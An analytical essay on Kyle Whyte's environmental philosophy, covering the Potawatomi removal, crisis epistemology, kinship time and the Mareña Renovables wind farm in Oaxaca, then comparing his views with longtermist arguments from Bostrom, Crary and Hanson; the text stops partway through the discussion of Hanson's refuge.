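# Kyle Whyte on kinship time, crisis and the ethics of the future

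## The Potawatomi removal and climate change as a repeated injury

Kyle Powys Whyte is an environmental philosopher at the University of Michigan, where he holds a chair, and an enrolled member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, a Native American people whose homelands lie around the Great Lakes and whose government is now based in Oklahoma. He works mainly on climate justice, which concerns how the causes and harms of climate change are distributed among peoples and who gets to decide how to respond. He argues that people who treat the present as an unprecedented emergency tend to excuse injustice in order to act quickly, and that they would do better to tell time by the state of their relationships of responsibility.

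That claim is in tension with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and some think this century is unusually dangerous. Whyte developed his critique of crisis thinking for a different subject, Indigenous peoples and climate change. It is hard to judge whether the critique also counts against an ethics built around the far future without knowing the history behind it.

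That history is one of settler colonialism, a form of colonial rule in which the newcomers stay, take the land and replace the institutions of the peoples already there. Whyte includes ecology in the definition in *Settler Colonialism, Ecology, and Environmental Injustice*. Indigenous peoples draw their economy, culture and self-government from relationships with the plants, animals and waters of a place, so settlers who remake the place for their own use dismantle all three, as well as the food supply.

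### The removal as a forced change of climate

On September 4, 1838, mounted militia drove 859 Potawatomi people out of their Indiana homes at gunpoint, by the count in the Kansas Historical Society's *Potawatomi Trail of Death*. They walked for two months. The Citizen Potawatomi Nation's *Remembering the Trail of Death and its impact on the Potawatomi people* (2020) gives the distance as 660 miles and the number of deaths as 42, mostly children and old people. At one point the column stopped because more than 300 of the marchers were sick.

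The march ended at Sugar Creek, on the Kansas prairie. Potawatomi medicines did not grow there, the staple foods were missing, and there were too few trees to build wigwams. A woodland people had to learn to live on the Great Plains while cholera and other diseases spread through the community. Kelli Mosteller, speaking as director of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation's Cultural Heritage Center, adds that the clan animals, from which Potawatomi families take their identity, did not live there either.

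In a short essay for the Blackwood Gallery in Toronto, Whyte (2018) describes the removal as a rapid adjustment to a completely different ecosystem and climate. His academic essay *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, from the same year, quotes the Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer on present-day global warming: "Once again, we are in a situation of forced climate change adaptation."

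This reading holds up fairly well against what people said at the time. Manzo (1982), in *Native Americans Euro-Americans some shared attitudes toward life in the prairies*, collected statements from federal records by the peoples whom the government was moving west. A spokesman for a united band of Potawatomi, Ottawa and Chippewa told officials that a country with so little timber gave his people little encouragement to farm. The band's chief, Billy Caldwell, called the region "unhealthy for people from a cold climate." (Others feared the reverse. A Kickapoo speaker expected the women and children to freeze, so nobody should picture a simple move from cold to warm.)

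But Manzo also found white settlers from wooded country making the same complaints about timber, sickness and winter, and he used the parallel to attack the stereotype of a mystical Indian harmony with nature. The difference he saw was that settlers who disliked the prairie could stay away, or leave if the farm failed, while the removed peoples could not legally leave. The injury seems to lie in this lack of choice. Whyte describes the Anishinaabe, the group of Great Lakes peoples that includes the Potawatomi, the Ojibwe and the Odawa, as people with a long history of migration, whose institutions changed form with the seasons. They were used to moving to new environments, but not to having another society decide whether, where and when they moved.

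According to the Citizen Potawatomi Nation's *Beginning of the end of Citizen Potawatomi displacement*, an 1861 treaty divided the Potawatomi reservation in Kansas into private plots. Those who accepted plots did so largely because officials warned that refusing might mean another removal. Although the treaty exempted the plots from tax until their owners became citizens, the government began collecting taxes almost immediately. It took the land of people who could not pay and sold it to railroads, which wanted the wooded riverside sections for their steam engines. After a second treaty, in 1867, the Citizen Potawatomi used the roughly $150,000 from the sale of their remaining land to buy a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. They paid for the journey themselves, and it was their third move in less than fifty years.

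### One set of laws, two harms

The railroad episode is a small instance of what Whyte (2017) describes across North America in *Is it Colonial Déjà Vu?*. He argues that colonial laws, policies and programs did much to open Indigenous territories to carbon-intensive industry, and that they are also a large part of why Indigenous peoples now face heightened risks from the climate change such industry causes. Whyte therefore compares climate injustice to déjà vu, since Indigenous peoples experience it as another round of the environmental change that colonialism has already inflicted on them.

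Settlers in Oklahoma privatized the land and then, as Whyte recounts, put in coal mines, oil wells, livestock and plowed fields. These industries added greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. Careless farming also left the soil vulnerable to drought, and the dust bowl of the 1930s followed. Today many Indigenous Oklahomans worry about how drought will affect their water, crops, health and energy supply, and they doubt that the state respects their self-determination enough for them to prepare. In the For The Wild interview *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, Whyte calls this a "double whammy", in which local damage makes way for an industrial economy that disrupts the global climate generations later.

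Some communities in the Arctic and on the Gulf of Mexico may have to relocate because of rising seas. Whyte traces their exposure to earlier pressure to give up more mobile ways of life and settle permanently on small islands. On the West Coast, warming threatens fish whose habitat the United States had already failed to protect, despite its treaties. In the Southwest, some tribes have been slow to adopt renewable energy because the United States redesigned their governments in the twentieth century around income from fossil fuels. The hazard in each case is physical, but the degree of exposure has a documented legal history.

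Farrell, Burow and colleagues, in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, assembled a new dataset to measure how general this pattern is across the United States. The University of Michigan's *Loss historical lands leaves Indigenous nations US more vulnerable climate change* reports that Indigenous nations have lost 98.9 percent of their historical land, and that the land they hold now faces more climate hazards and is less likely to lie over valuable oil and gas. These results fit both parts of Whyte's argument, since others ended up with the oil and gas while the dispossessed nations were left with more of the climate risk. Whyte co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for him. The association also doesn't show how much of today's risk these nations would have faced on their original lands. But Whyte's argument requires only that colonial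 law be a significant factor, and there is good evidence for that.

### Living in the ancestors' dystopia

Whyte argues that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have called a dystopia. Novelists, filmmakers and academics, by contrast, often present climate change as a coming dystopia of extinctions, rationing and mass relocation.

Whyte asks what the Anishinaabe who lived when the United States was first expanding into the Great Lakes would make of the present. They would see their descendants scattered as far as Kansas and Oklahoma, less healthy and less wealthy than their neighbors, and with little power to protect the land around them. They would learn that most Americans have never heard of the Anishinaabe. Whyte considers this dystopian because of the loss of collective agency, a people's ability to act together on its own decisions. Drawing on long conversations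 with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, he adds that when a community loses all local access to a plant or animal, the loss is comparable to the species' extinction, no matter how many survive elsewhere.

Whyte limits the claim to some Indigenous people and does not present it as a survey finding. He also objects to writers who treat Indigenous peoples as the last survivors of a vanishing world, because the people he has in mind went through the collapse and are still here. He further suggests, in what he calls a highly speculative idea, that many settlers of the same period would have been delighted by today's America, where their descendants can do business on Indigenous land without facing a powerful Indigenous alliance. He thinks environmentalists who hope to rescue Indigenous peoples often fail to notice that they are living in those settlers' fantasy.

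In the gallery essay, Whyte goes further and writes that he has yet to see a settler American or Canadian imagine a climate future more ecologically dire than what Indigenous peoples have already endured. This may well be true for particular communities, but it is too strong as a claim about every imagined future, because some people imagine human extinction. Whyte's own academic essay cites the scholar Audra Mitchell on how often people now mention it. Extinction would differ from every catastrophe on his list because nobody would be left to rebuild.

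### Jamieson and the word "unprecedented"

Whyte argues here against Dale Jamieson, a philosopher at New York University who wrote *Reason in a Dark Time*, a book on the failure to stop climate change. Whyte quotes Jamieson calling climate change an "unprecedented problem" and listing its drivers as greed, mendacity, ignorance, short-sightedness, powerful corporations, weak governments and indifferent citizens. Whyte replies that this list sounds a lot like settler colonialism, and that for Indigenous peoples the present ordeal is "bad, but not unprecedented."

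The original exchange reads rather differently. In *Reason in our dark time*, the interviewer Richard Marshall asked Jamieson about the barriers to meaningful action, and Jamieson called greed and the rest "all the usual barriers." He then said separately that climate change is unprecedented because billions of people drive it by emitting an invisible gas, each in negligible amounts, and that no existing system of decision-making can cope with that. So Jamieson agrees that the vices are old, but he calls the structure of the cause new. The Potawatomi removal had none of that structure. It had a starting date, armed men, and an official conductor, William Polke, who kept a journal.

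Jamieson is a poor example of crisis thinking in other ways. He complains in the same interview about people's indifference to history. Asked about tipping points, he says people love apocalypse, and he forecasts something closer to "business as usual, only worse." Like Whyte, he objects to treating stability as the normal condition from which the world is now departing.

With that cleared up, the two positions are mostly compatible. Dispossession, relocation, broken treaties and the severing of ties with other species have all happened before, often to the same peoples. The global scale is new. In 1838 the militia marched people into a different climate, whereas now the climate is changing where people already live. Calling the injury "repeated" also tends to hide that its physical cause is new. Even a tribe whose treaties the United States had fully honored would still face heat, drought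 and rising water from emissions on other continents. Whyte does not deny any of this. He calls fears of ecological catastrophe warranted, and he notes with approval that the literary scholar Janet Fiskio can describe climate change as unprecedented while criticizing apocalyptic stories about it.

A defender of Whyte could still object that talk of billions of negligible acts draws attention away from the particular laws and companies that opened the land. The objection has some merit, although Jamieson names corporate power in the same answer. Either way, the two-part argument about colonial law is unaffected, because it is about causes. Even if today's warming looked nothing like the removal of 1838, the same body of law could have helped to produce it and to leave certain peoples exposed to it.

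### Asking ancestors and descendants

Whyte proposes a conversation across generations in place of dread about an approaching crisis. He introduces it with the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means ancestor and descendant at the same time. The everyday sense is narrower, and the University of Wisconsin's *Anishinaabemowin Kinship Terms* translates the word as "great-grandparent, great-grandchild." The Ojibwe-language scholar Anton Treuer points out in *Aanikobijigan and Seven Generations Thinking in Ojibwe Culture* that the term so defined links seven generations, with the speaker in the middle.

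A kinship term is weak evidence for how a whole people experiences time, and Whyte relies little on it. He uses "spiraling time" to mean the experience of taking part in a continuing story with one's ancestors and descendants. People in such a story respond to what earlier generations did and anticipate what later ones will think. Over a lifetime, they also go from being descendants to being ancestors.

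In practice, this takes the form of what Whyte calls counterfactual dialogue. A community facing a decision picks a generation of ancestors and a generation of descendants. Its members then use stories, memories and whatever records exist to work out how each generation would interpret the situation and what it would advise. The dialogue starts from two questions that Whyte hears in everyday Indigenous conversation: how to return the ancestors' gifts, and how to become good ancestors in turn.

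In his own trial run, Whyte thinks the ancestors would be more surprised by the low standing of women, the lack of consent and trust between peoples, and the disregard for nonhuman beings than by the loss of plants and ceremonies. He expects descendants to care less about exact copies of old practices than about having spiritual lives, trustworthy leaders and meaningful dealings with nonhumans. If he is right, people should hand on certain qualities of relationships, which a newly invented practice can carry as well as an old one.

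Whyte says that his imagined dialogue with ancestors "does not require some ideal of causal accuracy," and he uses gender to explain what he means. When he imagines ancestors condemning patriarchy, he is making both a historical claim and a conditional one. The historical claim is that, as far as limited and often biased sources show, the ancestors lacked certain forms of oppression that Americans now take for granted. The conditional claim is that if the Anishinaabe system of seasonal government had ever flourished to its fullest, it could not have disrespected women as leaders and experts. Evidence could overturn the historical claim but could hardly affect the conditional one, because it concerns an ideal.

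This lets Whyte admit that real ancestors had many flaws, but an ancestor partly built from the ideals of the living will tend to agree with them. Whyte also doesn't say which generation to consult, and different generations might well give opposite advice. Everyone who plans for people not yet born faces part of this difficulty, since they too must guess what those people will want.

Whyte's fullest example is the forest of the Menominee, neighbors of the Potawatomi in what is now Wisconsin. The Menominee once moved with the seasons across some 10 million acres. American colonization left them a reservation of about 200,000 acres, and in the twentieth century the United States temporarily ended its relations with their government. In 1856, by Whyte's dating, they designed a timber enterprise that the smaller area could sustain. It now manages a forest of many species, unlike a single-species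 commercial plantation. The Menominee sell its timber, but they also hold ceremonies and gather plants there, and they speak of the older maples as elders from whom people can learn.

Whyte reads the founding decision as a dialogue with descendants. Negotiators in a weak position usually think about income, but he suggests that the Menominee of the nineteenth century "perhaps" also considered what the forest should mean to later generations, and saw in it a spiritual and cultural value that those generations would want. This account of the founders' reasoning is a reconstruction. Economic need may explain a good deal of the decision. Jeff Grignon, a Menominee tribal member whom Whyte quotes, says the people had to recognize the forest's economic value in order to survive. A single thriving forest also can't prove that imagined conversations with descendants lead to better decisions than an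 ordinary long-range plan.

Whyte writes that spiraling time "does not foreclose linear, future thinking." He illustrates this with Scott Lyons's description of the old Anishinaabe migration story, in which the travelers always had a destination in view and the destination kept changing. Running a sustained-yield forest requires linear thinking, because its managers must count years and volumes of timber to cut no faster than the trees grow back. So Whyte cannot be objecting to planning harvests for people not yet born when he criticizes how others think about the future.

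## The Oaxaca wind farm and the case against the ticking clock

Whyte objects to a kind of emergency thinking he calls crisis epistemology. In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte (2020) points out that colonizers have usually cited an emergency to justify their actions. In the nineteenth century, European and American powers forced Chinese laborers to extract guano in South America because intensive farming had worn out the soil at home. American missionaries who broke up Native families believed they were averting a spiritual catastrophe.

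In Whyte's account, people who sense that something terrible is imminent start looking for solutions at once. They presume that the crisis is unprecedented, so the past has few usable lessons. They also presume that it is urgent, so they must act fast, and they come to see the harm they do to others along the way as "unfortunate, but acceptable." The crisis may be real, but Whyte objects to what people let themselves ignore while they respond to it. He thinks they can do this with the best intentions.

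Whyte's example of the first presumption is the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts. He says that journalists, scientists and politicians wrongly present this as a first for the United States. The Potawatomi removal was one of many earlier resettlements, and in the twentieth century the government relocated Native families to large cities. Resettlement because of coastal erosion may well be new, but anyone who looks only at what is new will miss what they could learn from the older cases about who gets to decide, who ends up with the land, and how displaced people cope.

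Whyte's example of urgency is Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery in Oregon that the Dalles Dam flooded in the 1950s. The Cold War had persuaded American politicians that the country needed more power quickly. A senator saluted "our Indian friends" for "a great donation" to the dam, meaning that they had given up the only way of life some of them knew. He openly acknowledged the sacrifice because he thought national security justified it.

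Whyte finds the same attitude among people trying to stop climate change. He quotes Jonathan Logan of the activist group Extinction Rebellion, who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." In Uganda, a Dutch foundation and the national wildlife authority planted eucalyptus at Mount Elgon to offset the emissions of Dutch power companies. The wildlife authority violently drove out the Benet people who lived there, and park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004, according to a report by Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge that Whyte cites. Such harm can also undercut the climate goal. In British Columbia, power from the large Site C dam is set to crowd out renewable projects that some First Nations were developing on their own.

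As an alternative, Whyte offers an epistemology of coordination, which judges a situation by whether those involved have the relationships they need to respond to change together. It presumes that change is constant, and it doesn't require anyone to deny an emergency. The government's relocation of Native families to cities was a crisis for them. Whyte draws on research by Mishuana Goeman and Susan Lobo about the women who held urban Native communities together. In their homes, these women gave newcomers a bed, food, healing, and a link to the people they had left behind. Such relationships let people respond quickly without sacrificing anyone, but they have to exist before a crisis starts.

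### Telling time by relationships

Whyte (2021), in *Time as Kinship*, extends the criticism to clocks and calendars. He uses "linear time" to mean time told in identical units such as years. He acknowledges that climate scientists use it so that people can see their responsibilities, but he worries that a row of years with a deadline at the end turns into a ticking clock. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, has warned that renewables will probably have to supply 70 to 80 percent of electricity in 2050 to keep warming at 1.5 degrees, and a reader of that warning will naturally start counting down.

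Whyte compares the effect of a ticking clock to speed chess. With a timer running, he narrows his attention and falls back on familiar strategies, without asking where he got them or whether they are good. In an untimed game, he could question those strategies and consult other people. For governments and corporations, the familiar strategies include carbon markets and the belief that it is possible to move fast on Indigenous land without real consent or a fair sharing of the benefits.

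Whyte's other way of telling time depends on kinship, by which he means any relationship of mutual responsibility, whether or not it is a family tie. Believing that one has a responsibility isn't enough. The relationship also needs qualities such as consent, trust, reciprocity, transparency and confidentiality, which come in degrees and take time to grow.

His main example is a mentor and a mentee, an employee who wonders how long it will take to advance. In a workplace with a long record of good mentoring, the time passes smoothly, and people feel secure even if nobody remembers what year the good habits began. Where mentoring is missing, advancement feels a long way off, and a bad performance review can feel like the world crashing down. Whyte calls this kinship time, meaning time told through the past, present and possible future state of kinship relationships.

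Much of this is about how time feels, since a six-year wait for promotion is equally long in either office. But some of it is about what people can do. An employee with good mentors can get through a new software system or a hostile review that would drive an unsupported colleague to quit. On this reading, the state of a group's relationships helps predict how well it will respond to trouble, which is worth knowing in addition to the date.

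A more literal example comes from research by Samantha Chisholm Hatfield and colleagues with tribes of the Pacific Northwest. Oscar Hatfield, a Siletz elder, recalled that people didn't go eeling in spring until they saw the carpenter ants grow wings and fly off. Whyte says the purpose of the cue is to bring people together for the harvest, so the physical connection between ants and eels isn't the important thing. Oscar Hatfield's account gives the physical side more weight. People used the ants to judge when the weather was right, and he says the weather has changed so much that they can't do it anymore.

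### What happened to Mareña Renovables

Whyte tests the two ways of telling time on Mareña Renovables, a wind park that an international consortium planned for the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Told in linear time, he writes, the project was meant to prevent the emission of 879,000 tons of greenhouse gases, but he doesn't say over what period. The anthropologist Cymene Howe, in the *Introduction* to her study of the project, writes that it would have prevented almost 900,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year for two or perhaps three decades. Whyte's figure is therefore annual, and the total would have been about 18 to 26 million tons.

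Someone who counts time in years sees 132 turbines that could power more than 600,000 homes, and treats each year of negotiation as a loss. Whyte starts centuries earlier, relying on Isabel Altamirano-Jiménez's history of the Zapotec people of the isthmus, who resisted Spanish and then Mexican rule to keep their land tenure and their own law. That history left Indigenous communities with little reason to trust the state or the companies. Measured by trust, the project was nowhere near ready to build, however advanced the engineering. Altamirano-Jiménez adds that Indigenous farmers had no objection to wind power itself, but wanted a share of the benefits and wanted the developers to consult them collectively.

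The Inter-American Development Bank flagged the project as "high risk," partly because it could inflame existing conflicts, but still approved $72 million, according to the Coalition for Human Rights in Development's *Mareña Renovables/ Eólica del Sur*. The bank later found that local communities had not been adequately informed or consulted, EcoAméricas reported.

The wind farm was moved and built elsewhere, although Whyte writes that it "was eventually stopped in 2018," with the failure to consider Indigenous rights as a major factor. In January 2014 a spokesman for PGGM, a Dutch pension fund, confirmed that the park planned for a sandbar at San Dionisio del Mar would not be built, La Jornada (2014) reported. He said the project, with its 132 turbines, would move to two other sites in the region. According to Accountability Console's *Against the Wind*, the developers renamed the project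 Energía Eólica del Sur and moved it several miles away. The new host municipalities, Juchitán and El Espinal, both approved the park, Juchitán after an eight-month consultation under the energy ministry, according to BNamericas' *Indigenous Mexican community approves 396MW wind farm*. It opened in 2019 with the same number of turbines and the same capacity.

Whyte's date may come from the Mexican Supreme Court's rulings on the wind farm. North American Windpower's *Mexico Court Puts Stop 396 MW Wind Farm* describes an order that halted construction because the Zapotec community had a right to prior, free and informed consultation. But the halt was temporary, according to Mexico News Daily. Desinformémonos reported that the court then rejected several challenges to the consultation in the year before the park opened, so the judges seem to have allowed the project to proceed in 2018.

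The court record also contains a draft judgment from November 2018, the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Amparo en Revisión 601/2018* (2018). The names are blacked out, but the case appears to concern this park. Justice José Ramón Cossío Díaz proposed that the plaintiffs could sue because they identified themselves as Indigenous, which the other side had said was not enough. So the plaintiffs probably did not lose for lack of standing. The draft also dates the environmental permit to June 2014, before the consultation had finished. This timing fits the plaintiffs' complaint that officials asked for consent when the decision was already under way.

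Resistance saved the sandbar, but the investors built an equally large park nearby. This weakens the suggestion in Whyte's account, where developers ignore consent and lose their project, that haste defeats itself. If anything, it strengthens his description of how developers behave, since they took the old relationships for granted twice. Gunaa Sicarú, a French project at nearby Unión Hidalgo, would have been a better example of such a failure, because the authorities cancelled its contracts after a Zapotec community went to court. Mexico News Daily's *Indigenous community wins 5-year battle against Oaxaca wind farm* describes this as the first such federal cancellation on the isthmus in 15 years.

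### Deadlines and power

It's less clear that counting the years caused the harm. Altamirano-Jiménez found that industry leaders cited the urgency of climate change to justify their investments. That is good evidence that the deadline was useful to them, but rather poor evidence that it misled them. Investors have their own reasons to hurry, and they would presumably have wanted cheap land and neighbors who didn't object even without a climate target. In the *Joint Conclusion* to their paired books on the isthmus, Howe and Boyer write that developers commonly build wind parks on the same extractive model as fossil fuel and mining companies. Those industries were taking land this way long before anyone set a deadline for cutting emissions.

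Some of Whyte's own cases also suggest that injustice doesn't depend on counting time. The missionaries did harm with no date to count down to, while the Menominee count years to manage their forest without causing injustice. Counting can also protect people. The standard that developers violated on the isthmus requires free, *prior* and informed consent, and the Zapotec plaintiffs needed dates to show that the permits and the money had come first.

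A more modest version of the argument still holds. A deadline can lead sincere people to stop listening, and everyone else can use it as an excuse that sincere people will accept. Logan, the Extinction Rebellion activist, presumably had no land to gain when he dismissed social justice. Whyte comes close to this version when he says that people can easily abuse the two presumptions to advance colonial power. In *Time as Kinship* he puts more of the blame on the ticking clock itself. The Oaxaca case doesn't support that, because the companies would have had more money, better lawyers and the support of the state even without any target dates.

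### Whether kinship time can fail

Whyte claims that telling time through kinship "would not produce the problems of consent" that arose at Mareña. This is close to true by definition, because he counts consent among the qualities that kinship needs and holds that a climate solution must have those qualities from the start. Anyone who built without consent would therefore not be telling time through kinship in his sense. The comparison is also lopsided, because he judges linear time by how companies have used it and kinship time by how it would work if people lived up to it.

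An informative test would be whether people who think this way do better in practice, and some of Whyte's own evidence on this is awkward for his case. He quotes Mary Arquette on the Haudenosaunee, who had old ethical traditions of respect for animals and still overhunted beaver during the colonial fur trade. Arquette says that some people doubt whether the communities will ever recover from it. Colonial pressure explains part of the overhunting, but a tradition of kinship did not prevent it.

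People can also fake kinship. Whyte retells an Anishinaabe story which warns that newcomers may show the face of kinship to hide the face of death. He applies it to American officials of the 1930s, who presented themselves as allies against Native poverty while they remodeled tribal governments to resemble corporations. Something similar may have happened in Juchitán, where the Secretaría de Energía, Mexico's energy ministry, announced the consultation in the approved language of "prior, free and informed" participation. If critics of that process are right, officials can use the language of consent to excuse a project about as effectively as they can use a deadline.

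Even honest people disagree about what consent is. In a symposium described in Whitman College's *Consent and Carbon Mitigation* (2026), some participants seemed to want complete agreement within a community, while one was content to "agree to disagree" and move on. The difference matters a great deal on the isthmus, where Juchitán formally consented to the wind farm but some of its Zapotec residents went to court to oppose it. In *Time as Kinship*, Whyte doesn't explain how to judge the state of a relationship when members of a community disagree about it.

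Whyte may not need the strong claim. Elsewhere in the essay he says only that kinship time is "not likely" to go with negligent projects, and the idea works reasonably well as advice about what to check first. A bank would have learned more by asking whether anyone on the sandbar trusted the developers than from the number of turbines.

### Waiting while the gases build up

The chess analogy leaves out the most serious objection. In an untimed game the position stays the same while a player thinks, but carbon dioxide keeps accumulating in the atmosphere while people build trust. Warming depends mainly on total emissions to date, so a wind park that opens five years late doesn't make up for the extra carbon dioxide emitted during the delay.

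The Oaxaca case gives a rough idea of the cost. About five years passed between the end of the sandbar plan and the opening of Eólica del Sur. A park of this size running throughout that period would have prevented about 4.4 million tons of emissions at the rate Whyte quotes, or 2.8 million at the 567,000 tonnes a year that Mexico News Daily gives for the successor. (The sandbar park could not have started up at the moment investors gave up on it, so both numbers are on the high side.)

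Whyte insists that kinship time is "no less adamant about mitigating climate change." It makes repairing relationships the urgent task, so that people can act together. He has since gone further, arguing that respecting consent saves time. He published an essay called *Climate Action at the Speed of Consent* in 2024 and defended the idea in *Climate Action with Kyle Whyte*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Overthink. He says that carbon projects that companies impose on communities become fashionable, cause an uproar and lose public trust, so "in a lot of ways the consent way is faster." His example is the Yurok Tribe, which started from its ties to salmon and took care to bring along its own members and outsiders. It recovered forest that protects the river and stores carbon.

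The Oaxaca dates give this some support. The official consultation took eight months of the five years, and the developers had lost the first site by skipping that step. But if the consultation was as flawed as its critics say, eight months is a poor measure of how long consent takes. Whyte himself told Grist, in *To solve the climate crisis, we must first repair our relationships*, that trust might take years. He also explains in the podcast that fossil fuel industries grew so quickly in the United States because settlers could seize land without asking anyone. So ignoring consent can be very fast, at least while the people on the land have no power to stop it. Whyte's claim about speed probably holds where communities can block a project, but it is least reliable for communities with the least protection.

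Whyte also offers a way to avoid choosing between speed and consent in many places. He estimates that Indigenous peoples, Afro-descendant peoples and other local communities govern well over a quarter of the Earth's land, much of it forest in good condition. Governments could protect the carbon there by respecting land rights. But this would not replace the power stations that the turbines in Oaxaca were supposed to displace.

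Where speed and justice do conflict, Whyte is pessimistic. *Too late for indigenous climate justice* (Whyte 2020) introduces the relational tipping point, after which relationships are too damaged for action that is both fast and just. He thinks that Indigenous peoples and the societies around them have in a certain respect already passed it, before the ecological tipping point, and he concedes that repair may be too slow to prevent some of the dangers of climate change. When National Observer asked him in 2019 whether it was too late for Indigenous climate justice, he answered, "Well yeah, it is actually too late," but added that people could still learn a culture of consent.

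This concession is honest, but it doesn't settle how to weigh consent against delay. Whyte says there is "no such thing" as a climate solution that settles the technology first and asks about consent afterward. Taken strictly, that forbids building over a community's refusal even when delay means more warming. But the people harmed by that warming never consented to it either, and they include the coastal communities he worries about. He can describe both wrongs as failures of kinship, but he doesn't say which one to risk when there isn't time to avoid both.

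## A refuge against extinction and the dispute with longtermism

Whyte's main essays on time and crisis are about climate change and do not argue against longtermism. His CV (University of Michigan, 2026) lists no article or chapter with longtermism or existential risk in its title. The nearest is a 2022 handbook chapter on ancestry, crisis and ethics between generations. Other people have connected his work to longtermism, because many longtermists also think they live at a dangerous moment and have to act on it.

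Whyte and the longtermists both care about the far future. In his 2026 interview with Overthink, Whyte used his term "collective continuance" for long-term thinking in which people put the well-being of future generations above their own and find joy in doing so. Any dispute between them must be about what people may do now out of concern for the future.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

"The future could be very big," writes William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers who introduced the term longtermism, in a line that The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes from his 2022 book. Nick Bostrom, who coined the term existential risk, had put numbers on this idea two decades earlier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if an advanced civilization settled the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. It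 has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, there would be room for 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo more than 10 trillion lives. (With computer simulations of people in place of biological ones, he got about 10²⁹ lives a second.)

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favor speed. His reason was that a delay only postpones settlement, while extinction would prevent it permanently. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

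A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose settled galaxies would support good lives for T years, with equal value in each year. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of the total. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of the total, so the two balance when d = T/100. Galaxies last for billions of years, which makes d at least 10 million. (That assumes success was otherwise nearly certain. If it was an even bet, the break-even delay doubles.)

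The result depends on adding up value across people and time, and on counting the creation of an extra happy person as an improvement. Many people reject the last step, holding what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that morality concerns how well people's lives go and not how many people there are. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary treats the rejection of this intuition as one of two claims that set longtermists apart.

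Bostrom also considered someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a huge loss but one he put in the same range as world poverty and disease. Such a person might even have reason to hurry, since only rapid progress could let people alive now live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. Bostrom's case for speed therefore comes from concern for the living, and he concluded that those who count every possible future person should always choose safety over speed.

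### Whether longtermism is crisis thinking

Crisis epistemology presumes that the present is unprecedented and urgent. Crary thinks longtermists are also set apart by their claim that people now live "at a time uniquely important to humanity's future," which resembles the presumption that the present is unprecedented. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argued for this claim in a 2020 book because, in his view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power.

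But longtermists disagree about this. MacAskill has argued that the present is probably not the most influential time in history. Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement from which longtermism grew, is also skeptical, and thinks helping people out of poverty is worth doing either way. Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't require the claim, because it would apply in any century in which people could change the odds of survival.

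In the Overthink interview, Whyte gives controlled burning as an example of an old solution that people overlooked. Indigenous peoples had used it to prevent destructive wildfires, but the United States banned it, and it took non-Indigenous people a long time to see the need to bring it back. The lesson applies only partly to extinction. According to a research review, *Extinction of the human species*, anything that killed everyone would have to be either historically very improbable or unprecedented. Nobody has a traditional remedy for such an event, but many societies have lived through a collapse, and their experience would be useful to anyone planning for survivors.

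Bostrom's theory does not imply urgency. If the settled future would last a billion years, even a five-year delay to obtain people's consent would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than five in a billion. But this holds only if waiting does no harm beyond the lost time. Suppose humanity faces a one in a thousand risk of extinction every year, and some safeguard would remove it. Each year without the safeguard then carries a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk, which at Bostrom's rate is as bad as settling the stars a million years later. So longtermists who think this century is dangerous do face a ticking clock. It comes from their estimate of the risk, much as the climate activists' clock comes from the carbon dioxide that accumulates while people negotiate.

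The size of the stakes is probably more dangerous than the time pressure. If the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, raising the probability of settling it by one in a trillion would be worth 100 billion lives in expectation, counting only the first generation. Almost any injustice looks small next to that. Crary argues that this reasoning could justify nearly any means, including the deaths of millions in the near term. Someone could reason this way with no time pressure and still conclude that the harm was acceptable, so speed chess, Whyte's analogy for thinking under a deadline, would not describe the mistake.

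Longtermists usually reply that good consequences do not simply override people's rights, and that nobody should stake everything on one moral theory when all are uncertain. Crary acknowledges that many longtermists stress this uncertainty and that some actively oppose violent measures, but she finds too few safeguards in their theory.

She has a point about one way of handling uncertainty. Someone who gives Bostrom's view a 50 percent chance of being right, and simply multiplies, still has 50 billion expected lives to weigh against other concerns. Moral uncertainty protects people only if rights limit what anyone may trade away, because a large enough future will outweigh rights that are merely weighed against it. Longtermists can accept such limits, but Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't provide them. He wrote that ethical views with non-utilitarian elements "might or might not" lead to his conclusions,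 depending on the elements.

### Hanson's refuge

One example is an argument about a bunker. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson considered how a few people might survive a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The chapter appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008.

Hanson began by observing that the severity of many disasters seems to follow a power law, P(S > s) = ks⁻ᵅ. This gives the chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds s, where k is a constant and a higher α makes large disasters rarer. For deaths in war α is about 0.41, so doubling a death toll reduces the chance that a war exceeds it by only about a quarter. If the pattern holds for the largest wars, most of the expected deaths come from them.

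Whether a refuge could help depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they hardly differ, a disaster will leave either a great many survivors or none. In Hanson's illustration, the yearly extinction risk is then about one in a thousand, and only prevention can help. If people differ a lot, the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone falls below one in three million, but the chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people is one in 500,000. Hanson took 100 as the minimum for humanity to recover because groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. Near that threshold, a few dozen more survivors could determine whether humanity continues.

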